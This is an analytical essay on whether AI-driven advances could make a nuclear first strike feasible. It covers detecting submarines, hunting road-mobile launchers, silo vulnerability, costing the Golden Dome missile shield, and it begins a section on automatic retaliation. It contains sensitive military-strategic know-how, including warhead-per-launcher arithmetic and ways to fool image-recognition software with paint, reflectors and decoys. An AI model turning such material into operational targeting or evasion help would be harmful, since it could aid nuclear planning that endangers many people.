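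Defenders can also jam sonar with noise, send false echoes to radar satellites, and shine light up at laser satellites. Sending false echoes is difficult and requires knowing the satellite's position precisely. Laser satellites are easier to mislead, because a weak light at the surface can outshine the reflection from a deep submarine.

Quieter submarines would take longer to develop than systems to find them. Pimpale estimates that even with advanced AI, a new submarine design would take five to seven years to enter service, while a detection system could be ready in two to four. Stefanick expects only small gains from further quieting because the newest submarines' noise is already close to the background level in the ocean.

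Guarding the waters is more promising for Russia and China. Russia is building a network of seabed sensors called Harmony. In 2017 Chinese state media announced a plan to spend about $300 million on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. Both countries also have large stocks of naval mines and could place remote-controlled ones where American submarines would have to pass.

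Because of these defences, a hunter that spends months in a bastion may be found before it finds a missile submarine. If the defender's sensors detect hunters at an average rate *a*, and a hunter detects missile submarines at rate *b*, the chance that the hunter is found first is *a*/(*a* + *b*). When *a* is three times *b*, the defender finds the hunter first 75 percent of the time. A missile submarine can improve those odds through what the CIA called "delousing", which means passing over friendly sensors that may detect any submarine following it.

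### Whether submarines will stay hidden

Stefanick concludes that American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines will probably remain a reliable retaliatory force for at least 20 years. He argues mainly that new technology helps the defender first, because sensors and drones are easier to use near home than across a distant ocean. The naval scholar Norman Friedman also expected missile submarines to become less vulnerable.

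Stupples, an engineering professor, disagrees and argues that AI is making the ocean transparent. *Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian report, warns in its full title that the task of avoiding detection "may be insuperable". But The Guardian notes that much of the reported progress is speculative and that most of the claims come from China. Stefanick's analysis is the stronger evidence because it examines how sensor data becomes a usable track, a step at which many promising methods fail.

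The best argument against Stefanick is that he expects both sides' technology to improve in parallel, whereas Pimpale imagines one side making many years of progress in a few years while its rival keeps its old submarines. Public evidence may also understate how well submarines can be tracked. If Long and Green are right, most outside experts during the Cold War did not know how well the US Navy was tracking Soviet submarines. A government that could track submarines today would have good reason to keep that secret.

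The result of the window test depends heavily on whether decoys work. Suppose the leader needs 36 months to build a tracking system, in line with Pimpale's estimate, and its rival is 12 months behind in AI and notices the satellites after 12 months. If decoys and guarded waters work and take 18 months to prepare, the window is min(12 + 36, 12 + 18) − 36 = −6 months, meaning the defenses are ready six months before the tracking system. If only new submarines would help, and they take 72 months, the window is min(12 + 36, 12 + 72) − 36 = 12 months. As with cyberweapons, though, the rival's submarines could stay exposed for longer, because a matching tool would not protect them.

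A large search could also cause a crisis before it succeeds. In a war over Taiwan, American forces would hunt Chinese attack submarines in waters where China also keeps its missile submarines. Chinese commanders might not be able to tell which type the Americans were hunting. If China lost contact with several missile submarines, its leaders could conclude that the United States was preparing a nuclear strike, even if the US Navy had only been trying to protect its aircraft carriers.

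## Finding and destroying missiles on land

An attacker that found every missile submarine would still face Russian and Chinese missiles on land, some in silos and some on trucks that can drive away. The best-known hunt for missiles on trucks took place during the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq was firing Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Long and Green's *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* repeats the usual tally of about 1,500 US sorties against the launchers and no confirmed kills.

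The hunt failed largely because the United States had not prepared for it. When the war began on 17 January, the United States had not identified the sites that Iraqi crews had surveyed for launching, or their hiding places. The crews apparently got their orders by landline or courier, so they gave away little by radio. Pilots also took few risks, because Scuds were inaccurate, carried conventional warheads and did not threaten the United States.

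Long and Green consider the Scud hunt a misleading guide to a nuclear war. An attacker could study a rival's launchers for years beforehand and would accept far greater risks to destroy them. Scuds were also easier to move and hide than the SS-25, the Soviet road-mobile missile of the 1980s, because they weighed less than half as much. And a nuclear warhead can destroy a launcher without landing close to it.

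These are good reasons to expect better results than in 1991, but a disarming strike needs nearly complete success. In 1985 the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme to develop the ability to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of Soviet mobile missiles. Destroying 75 percent of 200 launchers would still leave 50. Most of what the programme achieved is still secret.

### Launchers in garrison and on the road

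By public estimates, Russia has roughly 200 road-mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles and China has somewhat over 100. India, Pakistan and North Korea also rely on mobile launchers, mostly for shorter-range missiles. The United States, Britain and France have no nuclear missiles on trucks.

Pimpale points out that in peacetime Russia and China keep their launchers in garrison, where they could be hit as fixed targets in a surprise attack. In a crisis the launchers would disperse. According to Forecast International's *Discretion Assured* (2022), China appears to plan to send its launchers to remote protected sites, while Russian crews would hide under thick forest canopy.

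A launcher in a remote forest is out of range of ordinary radio, so its crew depends on satellite links and high-frequency radio to receive a launch order. Any reply the crew sends can give away its position. Launchers also travel with other vehicles, typically a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a supply truck with a field kitchen and at least one security vehicle, and their crews may talk to each other by radio. An SS-25 weighs more than 100 tons, so it cannot use many roads or cross most open country.

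### What a search involves

A search for launchers has two steps. One sensor scans a large area for possible launchers, and a sharper one then checks whether each is a launcher or an ordinary lorry. Radar satellites suit the first step, and engineers have learned over the past few decades to make them detect moving vehicles. But a satellite in low orbit soon disappears over the horizon, so the search depends heavily on the revisit time, the gap between one look and the next.

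*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) models a search for mobile missiles in North Korea. It assumes that a satellite can detect moving trucks in a strip 150 kilometres wide. Each satellite would make about 2.5 usable passes a day and see, on average, 90 percent of the country's roads on each pass. If the United States and its allies pooled their military radar satellites, the gap between passes could fall to 24 minutes. Four drones circling 80 kilometres outside the border could continuously watch 54 percent of the roads, including many that the satellites also cover. Adding four stealthy drones inside the country would raise the drones' coverage to 97 percent.

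North Korea is small and has weak air defences. China is about 80 times larger, and both China and Russia could shoot at drones circling over their territory. Long and Green think stealthy drones could still enter western and perhaps central China by avoiding the densest defences, but a few such flights would provide much less coverage than constant surveillance of every road.

Keeping track of a launcher is also harder than seeing it once. A truck moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 12 kilometres in the 24 minutes between passes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 450 square kilometres. The attacker then has to work out which of the trucks in that circle it saw before. If it could look every two minutes, the circle would shrink to about 3 square kilometres.

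### How the attack area grows

An attacker that knows only where a launcher used to be can bombard the whole area the launcher could have reached since then. If the launcher can drive in any direction at speed *v*, that area after time *t* is π(*vt*)², so doubling the time quadruples the area.

The table assumes that a launcher drives at 30 kilometres an hour and that a warhead destroys any launcher within 4 kilometres, an area of about 50 square kilometres. The number of warheads is the area the launcher could have reached divided by the area one warhead covers. This is slightly too low, because the circles have to overlap to leave no gaps.

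| Time from last sighting to explosion | Distance driven | Area to attack | Warheads per launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7.5 km | 177 km² | 4 |
| 30 minutes | 15 km | 707 km² | 15 |
| 60 minutes | 30 km | 2,827 km² | 57 |
| 120 minutes | 60 km | 11,310 km² | 225 |

Suppose the attacker needs 35 minutes to transmit and analyse a satellite image, 10 minutes to decide and aim, and 15 minutes for the missile to arrive. The total is an hour, and the attacker needs 57 warheads per launcher. If AI cuts the first step to 5 minutes, the total falls to half an hour and the attacker needs only 15 warheads per launcher. Against 100 launchers, the attacker would need 1,500 warheads instead of 5,700. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, allowed the United States 1,550 deployed strategic warheads for all purposes.

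Faster analysis would help, because states already collect more images than people can examine. A senior American defence official, quoted in Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *The Increasingly Automated Hunt for Mobile Missile Launchers*, said that this largely manual process "has to become an automated one". Software can be trained on the many pictures of the launchers that China parades through Beijing.

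But even if analysis took no time, deciding, aiming and flying would still take 25 minutes in this example, and the attacker would need 10 warheads per launcher. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that AI could plausibly shrink the area to attack by orders of magnitude. Shrinking it 100-fold through speed alone would require cutting the total time from an hour to 6 minutes, which is less than the missile's flight time, so the attacker would have to predict where the launcher was going, or keep watching it and redirect the missile in flight.

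The circle overstates the number of warheads needed where roads are few. On a single road with no junctions, the launcher could be anywhere along 30 kilometres after half an hour, and 4 warheads would cover the whole stretch. If the launcher drove at 60 kilometres an hour instead of 30, the number needed to cover the circle would rise from 15 back to 57, which could cancel everything the attacker gained from faster image analysis.

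### Why silos are easier targets

A silo cannot move, so it survives only if it can withstand a near miss. Lieber and Press calculated how likely a single American warhead was to destroy a silo built to withstand a blast pressure of 3,000 pounds per square inch. The chance rose from 54 percent in 1985 to 74 percent in 2017 for the best land-based missile, and from 9 to 80 percent for the best submarine-launched missile.

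Dust used to limit the benefit of firing several warheads at each silo. A warhead that exploded nearby without destroying the silo would throw up a cloud of dust that could wreck any warhead arriving in the next 20 minutes or so. Modern warheads seldom miss narrowly. Most that fail do so because they malfunction, which usually leaves no dust cloud over the target, so planners can assign a third warhead to each silo.

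Lieber and Press applied these numbers to a force of 200 silos. Two 1985 warheads per silo would have left 42 silos intact. They then modelled modern submarine-launched missiles that work 90 percent of the time. If the attacker could quickly replace any missile that failed during launch, two warheads per silo would be expected to destroy all 200. Three warheads per silo would do the same without replacements.

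An attack expected to destroy every silo may still leave some intact. If three warheads are aimed at each silo and each has a 90 percent chance of destroying it, all three fail once in 1,000 times. An attack on 200 silos would then destroy all of them only 82 percent of the time (0.999²⁰⁰), assuming the missiles have no shared fault that makes several warheads fail together.

More accurate weapons could also kill far fewer people. An explosion close to the ground sucks up debris and spreads it as radioactive fallout, whereas a small explosion at the right height produces very little fallout. To destroy a silo built to withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch with so little fallout, a weapon can have a yield of at most 0.35 kilotons, so it must land within about 10 to 15 metres of its target. Lieber and Press simulated attacks on five hardened sites in North Korea. In the simulation, ten 455-kiloton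 warheads killed millions of people across the peninsula. Twenty 0.3-kiloton bombs caused a number of deaths comparable to a conventional campaign, provided that the sites were outside cities.

Low-casualty strikes weaken one of the political restraints on a first strike. However, the simulation uses gravity bombs, which aircraft have to drop. Bombers might be able to hit five sites in North Korea, but they could hardly reach hundreds of silos deep inside Russia or China undetected. Missiles would deliver small warheads faster but would need comparable precision, about 50 metres for a 5-kiloton warhead.

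Lieber and Press acknowledge that their results come from a model. A real attack would also depend on crew skill, the quality of intelligence and whether the victim launched its missiles on warning. Still, their conclusion about silos is hard to dispute, and it depends little on AI. A state that decides to ride out an attack cannot count on its silos alone, which makes its submarines and mobile launchers more important.

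### Radar satellites that never look away

The United States proposed a network called Space Radar in the 2000s, partly to follow mobile missiles, but never built it. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, the Chinese physicist Li (2007) doubted that it could have kept track of China's DF-31 launchers if their crews had taken fairly simple countermeasures. He still considered the launchers vulnerable because the American arsenal was so large.

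In his 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, Thomas MacDonald designed several networks of radar satellites and simulated how often each would detect a mobile missile launcher. He then modelled the nuclear attack that would follow, against both a major power and a weaker one. Depending on the conditions, tracking the launchers required 50 or more satellites and would cost on the order of a few hundred billion dollars. The defender could defeat such a network with countermeasures that were cheap or already available. MacDonald therefore thought radar satellites were unlikely to meaningfully threaten mobile missiles.

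Pimpale disputes the first half of this result. He expects a leader in AI to build satellites so cheaply that one network could search for both submarines and launchers. If costs fell tenfold, as he expects, the price of MacDonald's network would drop from roughly $300 billion to roughly $30 billion, which a superpower could easily afford. But cheaper satellites would not change MacDonald's second finding, that a net can block their radar.

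A more serious objection is that Li and MacDonald examined only radar satellites. Long and Green list other sources of information: intercepted radio signals, stealthy drones, and ground sensors small enough to disguise as rocks, which detect the vibration, heat or magnetism of passing vehicles. An attacker could also hide a tracking device on a launcher. A net over a road would not prevent an attacker from intercepting radio signals or a ground sensor from detecting a 100-ton truck. But the attacker would have to plant the ground sensors and tracking devices deep inside a nuclear-armed state, and the defender may find them.

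### Nets, tunnels and decoys

Most ways of hiding a launcher are old and cheap. Crews can drive at night or under cloud to avoid optical cameras, and they can stop under bridges or in tunnels when a radar satellite is due. Wire netting over a stretch of road can hide whether a launcher is underneath. A launcher can also pass for something else. Russia has advertised a cruise-missile launcher that looks like a shipping container.

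Decoys force the attacker to choose between wasting warheads and missing targets. If there are 100 launchers and 300 decoys, and each takes 15 warheads to destroy, an attacker that cannot tell them apart needs 6,000 warheads instead of 1,500. Software that correctly rejects 90 percent of the decoys but also rejects 2 percent of the real launchers would reduce the number needed to 1,920. On average, two missiles would then survive because the software misclassified their launchers as decoys.

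In a war, the defender could attack the satellites and move its launchers during the resulting gap in coverage. Russia and China are improving their anti-satellite weapons. Attacking satellites in peacetime would be a serious provocation, and in a crisis it could look like the first move of a nuclear attack.

Lieber and Press expect the hunters to win this contest more often than not. The hunters are usually richer, and the hider has to defeat every type of sensor at once. Many countermeasures also create new weaknesses. Crews that stay off the radio are harder to find but easier to cut off from their commanders. Launchers that avoid coastal roads, where offshore drones could see them, crowd into a smaller area inland. Chinese planners assume that the United States has found their underground sites, because tunnels are hard to dig in secret.

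This is convincing for North Korea, which has little money and little territory, but less so for Russia and China. Both can afford several countermeasures at once, and their size makes searching harder. Even if an attacker could watch half of Siberia perfectly, it would still have to search the other half. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) adds that a state can offset better tracking by building more nuclear weapons, which protects its deterrent but leads to an arms race. Hiding launchers has also become a concern for the United States. *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling, 2026) treats as an open question whether the US Army's and Marine Corps' own mobile launchers could survive Chinese surveillance.

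### AI that helps the hider

Geist, the RAND scholar who expects AI to act as a "fog of war machine", thinks AI may help the hider more than the seeker. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, think that new technologies could let states watch mobile launchers, submarines and bombers continuously, but could also give them more robust communications and new ways to deceive an adversary.

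Some tricks that would not fool a person can fool image-recognition software. The software learns which patterns tend to go with a launcher, and some of them may have nothing to do with the missile, such as the spacing of the escort vehicles or the shape of a cover. A pattern of paint that looks meaningless to an analyst can make the software misclassify a truck, and metal reflectors can give a cheap trailer the radar signature of a large vehicle. The defender also controls much of what the attacker's software learns from, and could parade its launchers with one outline for years, then change the outline in a crisis.

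AI would make such tricks easier to design. A defender could train recognition software on satellite images of its own launchers, test thousands of disguises against it, and keep those that fooled it. It could also plan the movements of hundreds of real and decoy convoys so that the decoys did not stand out. The defender can measure how well a disguise works because it knows where every launcher is, while the attacker cannot be sure it has found them all.

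The defender does not know what software the attacker uses, and a disguise that fools one system may fail against another system or a second type of sensor. Paint, for example, does not change a radar image. Simple physical measures, such as decoy convoys that actually move, are therefore probably more reliable than patterns designed to fool a particular program.

A harder objection for Geist to answer is that a country may not notice a rival's better software for analysing old images until it is too late to react. Lieber and Press call concealment a "fail deadly" strategy because hidden weapons can go from safe to completely vulnerable almost overnight if an adversary learns how to find them, and their owner may not know. The Soviet Union, for example, took several years to learn how well the US Navy could follow its submarines.

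An attacker could also use an AI system to analyse years of old images and intercepted signals, which record the launchers' exercises, usual roads, fuel stops and hiding places. Piecing these together could show where to look before the launchers left their garrisons, information the Americans lacked in 1991.

Under the window test, the result then depends on when the defender starts to react. Suppose the leader needs 6 months to build such software. Its rival is 7 months behind in AI and needs the same 6 months to build its own. The rival notices nothing for 18 months, then takes 6 months to put up nets and deploy decoys. The window is min(7 + 6, 18 + 6) − 6 = 7 months. But the rival's own software would not hide its trucks, so they would stay exposed for 18 months, until the nets and decoys were ready. If the rival assumed the worst and started on countermeasures as soon as the leader had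 the AI, the window would be min(7 + 6, 0 + 6) − 6 = 0.

Russia and China have good reason to assume the worst, because nets and decoys cost little compared with the missiles they protect. Old images also become much less useful if the crews use new sites in wartime. But these measures only help once the launchers leave their garrisons, and the attacker may see them leave. Long and Green warn that signs of dispersal could create a dangerous window of opportunity for the United States in a crisis. A president might learn that the launchers were still easy to hit but would soon be scattered across the forests.

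## Golden Dome and the cost of stopping the missiles that survive

An attacker that misses a few mobile launchers or a submarine could still escape retaliation by shooting down the missiles they fire. The United States is building a national missile shield, Golden Dome, and hopes to finish it in 2035. No version with a public cost estimate would stop a full Russian or Chinese attack. But after a successful first strike, the shield would have to stop only the missiles that survived.

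### What the United States is building

President Trump ordered the Golden Dome shield in January 2025 to defend against every kind of missile attack, including by Russia and China. In September 2026 the general in charge, Michael Guetlein, described a much smaller first goal. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the first stage would connect weapons and sensors the armed forces already have. By 2028 it should protect against a "rogue" state such as North Korea or a surprise strike meant to kill American leaders. A second stage, due in 2035, would add technology that is not ready yet, such as directed-energy weapons.

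The most disputed part of Golden Dome is a network of interceptors in orbit. The Space Force has promised 12 companies up to $3.2 billion for prototypes. At the first milestone, companies had to send data from sensors to interceptors and test their engines on the ground. Guetlein announced in August that all 12 had passed. But in November the Pentagon dropped five companies from parts of the competition because they had performed poorly at that milestone, according to Reuters' *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*. SpaceX lost its place in the software contest but stayed in the hardware contest.

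Flight tests of Golden Dome's orbital interceptors should begin in 2027. The final test, in which an interceptor must destroy a missile in flight, will not come until 2029 (Jamison, *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*, 2026). The Pentagon could start buying the interceptors in 2030, so the 2028 stage will have to rely mainly on land- and sea-based weapons.

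The programme's funding is also uncertain. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that Congress gave it nearly $25 billion in 2025. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $17.1 billion through a one-time spending bill and only $398 million in its regular budget. Senators involved in the budget process and in the Republican leadership doubted this plan, and a Senate committee proposed adding $9.4 billion to the regular budget instead. Guetlein has told lawmakers that he will not put interceptors that hit missiles in their first minutes of flight into production unless the interceptors are affordable.

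### What each estimate would buy

Guetlein expects Golden Dome to cost $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) that a shield meeting the goals of Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Pentagon has kept its design secret, so CBO priced its own.

Guetlein objects that outsiders are "not estimating what I'm building". Todd Harrison, a defence budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, agrees, but he argues in Defense One's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026) that the gap between the cost estimates can only mean the Pentagon is not building what the order described. The modest goal for 2028 supports his argument.

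| Estimate | Cost | What it would defend against |
|---|---|---|
| Guetlein | $185 billion through 2035 | At first, an attack by a rogue state or a strike on American leaders |
| CBO, without space interceptors | $448 billion over 20 years | A limited attack, but only after the missiles' first minutes of flight |
| Harrison | About $1 trillion over 20 years | 5 missiles just after launch, 50 hypersonic weapons and 50 warheads in space |
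| CBO, full system | $1.2 trillion over 20 years | An attack by a regional power or a small Russian or Chinese one, including 10 missiles at once just after launch |

Harrison has estimated that other designs would cost between $250 billion and $2.4 trillion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's would cost around $3.5 trillion. The estimates vary mainly with the number of interceptors in space.

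### Why so many interceptors have to be in orbit

A long-range missile is easiest to see in its boost phase, the three to five minutes when its engines are burning. It has not yet released any decoys, and destroying it also destroys every warhead on board. In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space for about 20 minutes, possibly among decoys. In the terminal phase, they fall back through the air, which slows light decoys and so helps the defence tell them from warheads. By then the defence has less than 30 seconds to act, and each battery can protect only a small area.

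To hit a missile in its boost phase, an interceptor must already be nearby. Ships and ground bases are usually too far from launch sites deep inside Russia or China, so the interceptors have to be in orbit, at an altitude of 300 to 500 kilometres. An interceptor that low cannot stay above one place, so it spends nearly all its time out of reach of any particular launch site.

TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* reports CBO's calculation that a defence able to take two shots at each of 10 missiles would need 7,800 interceptors in orbit to keep 20 within range at all times. The thin air at that altitude would drag the satellites down after about five years, so the United States would need roughly 30,000 of them over 20 years. At an average of $22 million per satellite, plus operating costs, the space layer would cost $743 billion, or about $74 billion for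 each missile it can attack at once.

If the number of satellites grows in proportion to the number of missiles, each additional missile launched from the same area at the same time requires another 780 satellites. Harrison therefore says that space interceptors "do not scale" and that no prototype test can change this, because the problem comes from how satellites move.

Reported spending plans are far too small for such a network. JNS's *US Space Force awards Golden Dome prototype contracts* cites a 2025 estimate that production contracts would be worth $1.8 billion to $3.4 billion a year. At CBO's price, that would buy about 80 to 155 interceptors a year and keep roughly 400 to 770 in orbit, which could attack one missile at best.

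The defence does better if the missiles are far apart. Trucks that survive a first strike might be scattered across Siberia with one missile each, and different satellites could attack them. A surviving submarine is much harder to stop, since it may carry 10 to 20 missiles and can fire them in quick succession from one spot. CBO's network could run out of interceptors before the submarine had fired all its missiles.

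### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio is the amount a defender must spend to offset each dollar an attacker spends on weapons. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the ratio is 10 to 1, and the attacker can exhaust the defender's budget by building more missiles. After a disarming strike, the country that struck first becomes the defender, because it must intercept the missiles its victim fires back, while the victim only has to get missiles through.

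Earlier American missile defenses ran into this problem. In the late 1950s the United States began developing Nike Zeus, an interceptor that hit mock warheads in tests. Its planners expected to face a few dozen Soviet missiles, but the Soviet force soon grew far beyond that. Brilliant Pebbles, a late-1980s plan that grew out of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, would have put thousands of small interceptors in orbit, each able to pursue a missile by itself. The United States abandoned it, largely because of the cost.

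Pimpale argues that a large lead in AI could reverse the cost ratio between interceptors and missiles, because aerospace companies employ many engineers, managers and compliance staff whose work AI could take over. In his example, the cost of an interceptor falls to $100,000 while a missile still costs $1 million, so the leader spends 10 cents to cancel each dollar the rival spends on missiles.

In his longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of a ground-based interceptor from about $70 million to $3 million, and each interceptor could release tens of small vehicles that home in on separate targets. He also proposes a modern version of Brilliant Pebbles, with about 100,000 interceptors in orbit for roughly $20 billion. At CBO's ratio of 780 interceptors per missile, they could attack about 128 missiles at once, more than any one submarine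 carries.

### Whether AI could cut costs that far

Pimpale predicts a tenfold cut in costs, which would bring his $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, only matching the price of the missile. Getting to his $100,000 interceptor would require a hundredfold cut.

The space network needs an even larger cost reduction. At $20 billion for 100,000 interceptors, each would cost $200,000, about 1/110 of CBO's estimate. CBO assumes a launch price of $500 per kilogram, which is lower than today's. At that price, launching 400 kilograms would use the entire $200,000, leaving no money for the interceptor itself.

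The accounts of Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, Pimpale's two examples, suggest much smaller savings. Production makes up 51 percent of spending at one company and 31 percent at the other, and the rest goes to research and overhead. If AI cut research and overhead by 90 percent and left production unchanged, total costs would fall to about 56 percent of today's level at the first company and 38 percent at the second.

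| What becomes 90 percent cheaper | Production is 51% of spending | Production is 31% of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Research and overhead | 1.8 times cheaper overall | 2.6 times cheaper overall |
| Research, overhead and half of production | 3.0 times | 4.2 times |
| Everything | 10 times | 10 times |

Pimpale replies that production costs also include a lot of office work. A company that buys a component also pays for its supplier's research and testing, which is why a star tracker can cost so much more than its parts. Military products cost more still because they require extra paperwork and staff with security clearances. He argues that an AI system would need clearance only once.

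This is a good reason to expect larger savings than the first row of the table shows. The second row roughly allows for it by assuming that half of all production cost is work that AI can do. Even then, costs fall only three- or fourfold. Part of the saving would also come from larger orders rather than from AI. Star trackers are expensive because companies sell few of them, and anyone who ordered 100,000 could spread the testing costs. CBO's $22 million is already an average over about 30,000 satellites, so it probably includes some of this benefit.

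Pimpale's example also assumes that one interceptor stops one missile. He puts the success rate of today's American ground-based interceptors at 55 percent, so the defence needs four shots for a 96 percent chance of stopping one warhead. The United States has 44 of these interceptors, enough for 11 warheads, and would have about a 63 percent chance of stopping all 11 if the failures were independent. At four shots per warhead, the defence would use 16 interceptors against a missile carrying four warheads. The next table shows what the leader would then pay for each dollar its rival spends on $1 million missiles.

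| Price of an interceptor | 1 per missile | 4 per missile | 16 per missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 | $40 | $160 |
| $1 million | $1 | $4 | $16 |
| $100,000 | $0.10 | $0.40 | $1.60 |

At 16 interceptors per missile, the shield still costs more than the missiles, even after the hundredfold cut. Interceptors that carry many homing vehicles would improve the ratio, as would hitting missiles in the boost phase, before they release their warheads.

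Pimpale argues more convincingly that the first strike would destroy most of the missiles the shield would otherwise have to stop. If the strike destroys 99 of every 100 missiles, the rival has to build 100 more to gain one more survivor. At $1 million each, those missiles cost $100 million. The leader could fire four interceptors at the survivor for $40 million, using the $10 million price in Pimpale's example, and still spend less on defence than its rival spent on missiles. At the roughly $70 million he gives for a ground-based interceptor today, four would cost $280 million, so the price would have to fall below $25 million for the leader to spend less. The leader would also have to pay for the weapons that destroyed the other 99 missiles. The saving disappears if the strike does worse than planned. At a 90 percent success rate, the rival gains a survivor for only $10 million, while four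 interceptors still cost $40 million. A cheap shield is therefore most useful to a country that can already find almost all of its rival's missiles.

### Faster industrial growth

Robots could lower the production costs that office automation does not reduce, though Pimpale's forecast does not depend on them. If AI designed the factories and robots built and ran them, the leader could use its output to make more robots and factories. Its economy might then grow many times faster than its rival's.

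Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one grows by 30 percent a year while the other grows by 3 percent. After ten years the first economy is about ten times larger. It could spend $10 for every $1 its rival spends while using the same share of its income. A cost-exchange ratio of 10 to 1 would then no longer protect the rival, even if interceptors got no cheaper.

The United States is already far richer than Russia but has no shield against Russia's arsenal. This is only a partial test of whether greater wealth can buy a shield, because the United States has never spent a large share of its income on one. It does show that a richer country also needs the political will to fund a shield for many years.

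The growth rate of interceptor production matters as much for how quickly the leader can deploy a defense as for what it costs. A factory that makes 1,000 interceptors a year can never keep more than about 5,000 in orbit, since each lasts five years. If the leader doubled its output every year from that starting point, it would have 100,000 in orbit in the seventh year, or before the end of the fourth if it doubled output every six months.

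But robots still need materials, and a mine or chemical plant can take years to open. Pimpale considers mass production the main technical uncertainty, because much manufacturing skill is learned through practice and has never been written down. He also accepts that physical tests will limit how fast projects can go once AI has sped up everything else. If tests make up 30 percent of a project's time and cannot go faster, the whole project can be at most 3.3 times faster.

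Launch capacity is a smaller obstacle if the interceptors are light. At 400 kilograms each, 100,000 of them would weigh 40,000 tonnes. A rocket that lifts 100 tonnes could launch them in 400 flights, or about two a week for four years. If each interceptor weighed two tonnes, the leader would need about ten flights a week. Rivals would see those launches, and Pimpale accepts that nobody could disguise such a network or a large field of ground-based interceptors.

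### Decoys, salvos and attacks on the shield

A rival that sees the shield early has time to prepare, and Winter-Levy lists several cheap ways to get past it: launching from unexpected directions, sending many missiles at once, surrounding warheads with decoys, and striking the defence itself. He points to a paper on this contest between attacker and defender by Laura Grego, a physicist who studies missile defence.

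Decoys work best in space, where a light balloon moves just like a heavy warhead. Suppose 20 warheads survive a first strike and each travels with nine decoys. The defence sees 200 objects, and at four shots each it needs 800 interceptors. CBO's design has 180 large ground-based interceptors. If software could tell every warhead from the decoys, 80 would be enough. With software that rejected 95 percent of the decoys but also 1 percent of the warheads, the defence would need about 115, and there would be an 18 percent chance that the software had rejected at least one warhead.

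AI could probably help a missile shield most by telling warheads from decoys. Guetlein hopes that AI and directed-energy weapons will lower the cost of each interception, and Pimpale suggests using lasers to examine objects in space. Winter-Levy replies that the software would have to learn from data on the rival's decoys, and the rival can hide that data. The rival could even change how its missiles behave in tests, so that anyone watching would train on misleading examples.

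Boost-phase interceptors avoid the decoy problem but are easier to exhaust. A rival could open a gap in a constellation of 7,800 satellites by shooting down the 20 or so within range of one launch site, or by launching old missiles without warheads to draw their fire. Other satellites would arrive within minutes, but missiles waiting nearby might get through first. This tactic requires good timing, which would be difficult for scattered crews whose command system had just come under attack, but easier for a single submarine captain with a full load of missiles.

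Hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere, are harder to hit than ordinary warheads but take up much more room on a missile. According to Pimpale, Russia's Sarmat missile can carry 16 ordinary warheads or three Avangard gliders. If only a few missiles survive, loading them with gliders could therefore help the defence by giving it fewer targets.

### Weapons that go around the shield

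Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a nuclear weapon that arrives by another route. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could supposedly travel thousands of miles and explode off a coastal city. It is also developing Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could take a long route around the defences. Winter-Levy adds that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into a rival's territory in advance, as Ukraine smuggled weapons deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

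Pimpale considers Poseidon the least credible of these threats. Nobody has confirmed that it works, it can reach only coastal targets, and a first strike could destroy most of the submarines that carry it. But he concedes that Russia could place it on the seabed beforehand. Retaliation can deter even if the torpedo takes days to cross an ocean. Smuggled devices need no launcher, but a state that hid them abroad would risk starting a war if anyone found one.

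These weapons matter because a few would be enough for effective retaliation. A country leading in AI that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on interceptors could still lose New York or Shanghai to one torpedo. To be confident of escaping retaliation, it would also have to guard its harbours and borders and know about every unusual weapon its rival had built.

### How soon a shield could be ready

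Pimpale expects a shield against a weakened retaliation to take three to five years to build, even with advanced AI. Suppose the leader needs 48 months. Its rival is 12 months behind in AI, notices the launches after 6 months, and needs another 30 months to fit better decoys and practise firing in salvos. The window test gives min(12 + 48, 6 + 30) − 48 = −12 months, so the rival's countermeasures are ready a year before the shield. If decoys fail and the rival needs 60 months to develop a new weapon that avoids the shield, the window lasts min(12 + 48, 6 + 60) − 48 = 12 months. It closes when the rival completes its own shield, which would protect it from the leader's missiles even though the rival's missiles might still not get through.

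The leader would also have to keep replacing its interceptor satellites. If it spent four years filling the orbits, the first interceptors would begin to fall out of orbit about a year after it launched the last ones. A network of 100,000 would need 20,000 replacements every year.

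## Automatic retaliation, AI advisers and shorter warning

A state that fears losing its missiles in a first strike can change the rules for launching them sooner than it can build better decoys or quieter submarines. It can let officers fire without an order from the capital, launch as soon as its sensors indicate an attack, or prepare a system that passes on the launch order after its leaders are dead. These steps make a disarming strike less attractive but raise the risk of a nuclear war starting by mistake.

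### Perimeter and the letters of last resort

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which many Western writers call "Dead Hand", was meant to ensure retaliation even if an American strike killed the Soviet leaders before they could order it. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes three conditions that had to be met before the authority to launch passed to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. Someone first had to switch the system on. Its radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors then had to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, and its communications link to the leadership had to be dead.

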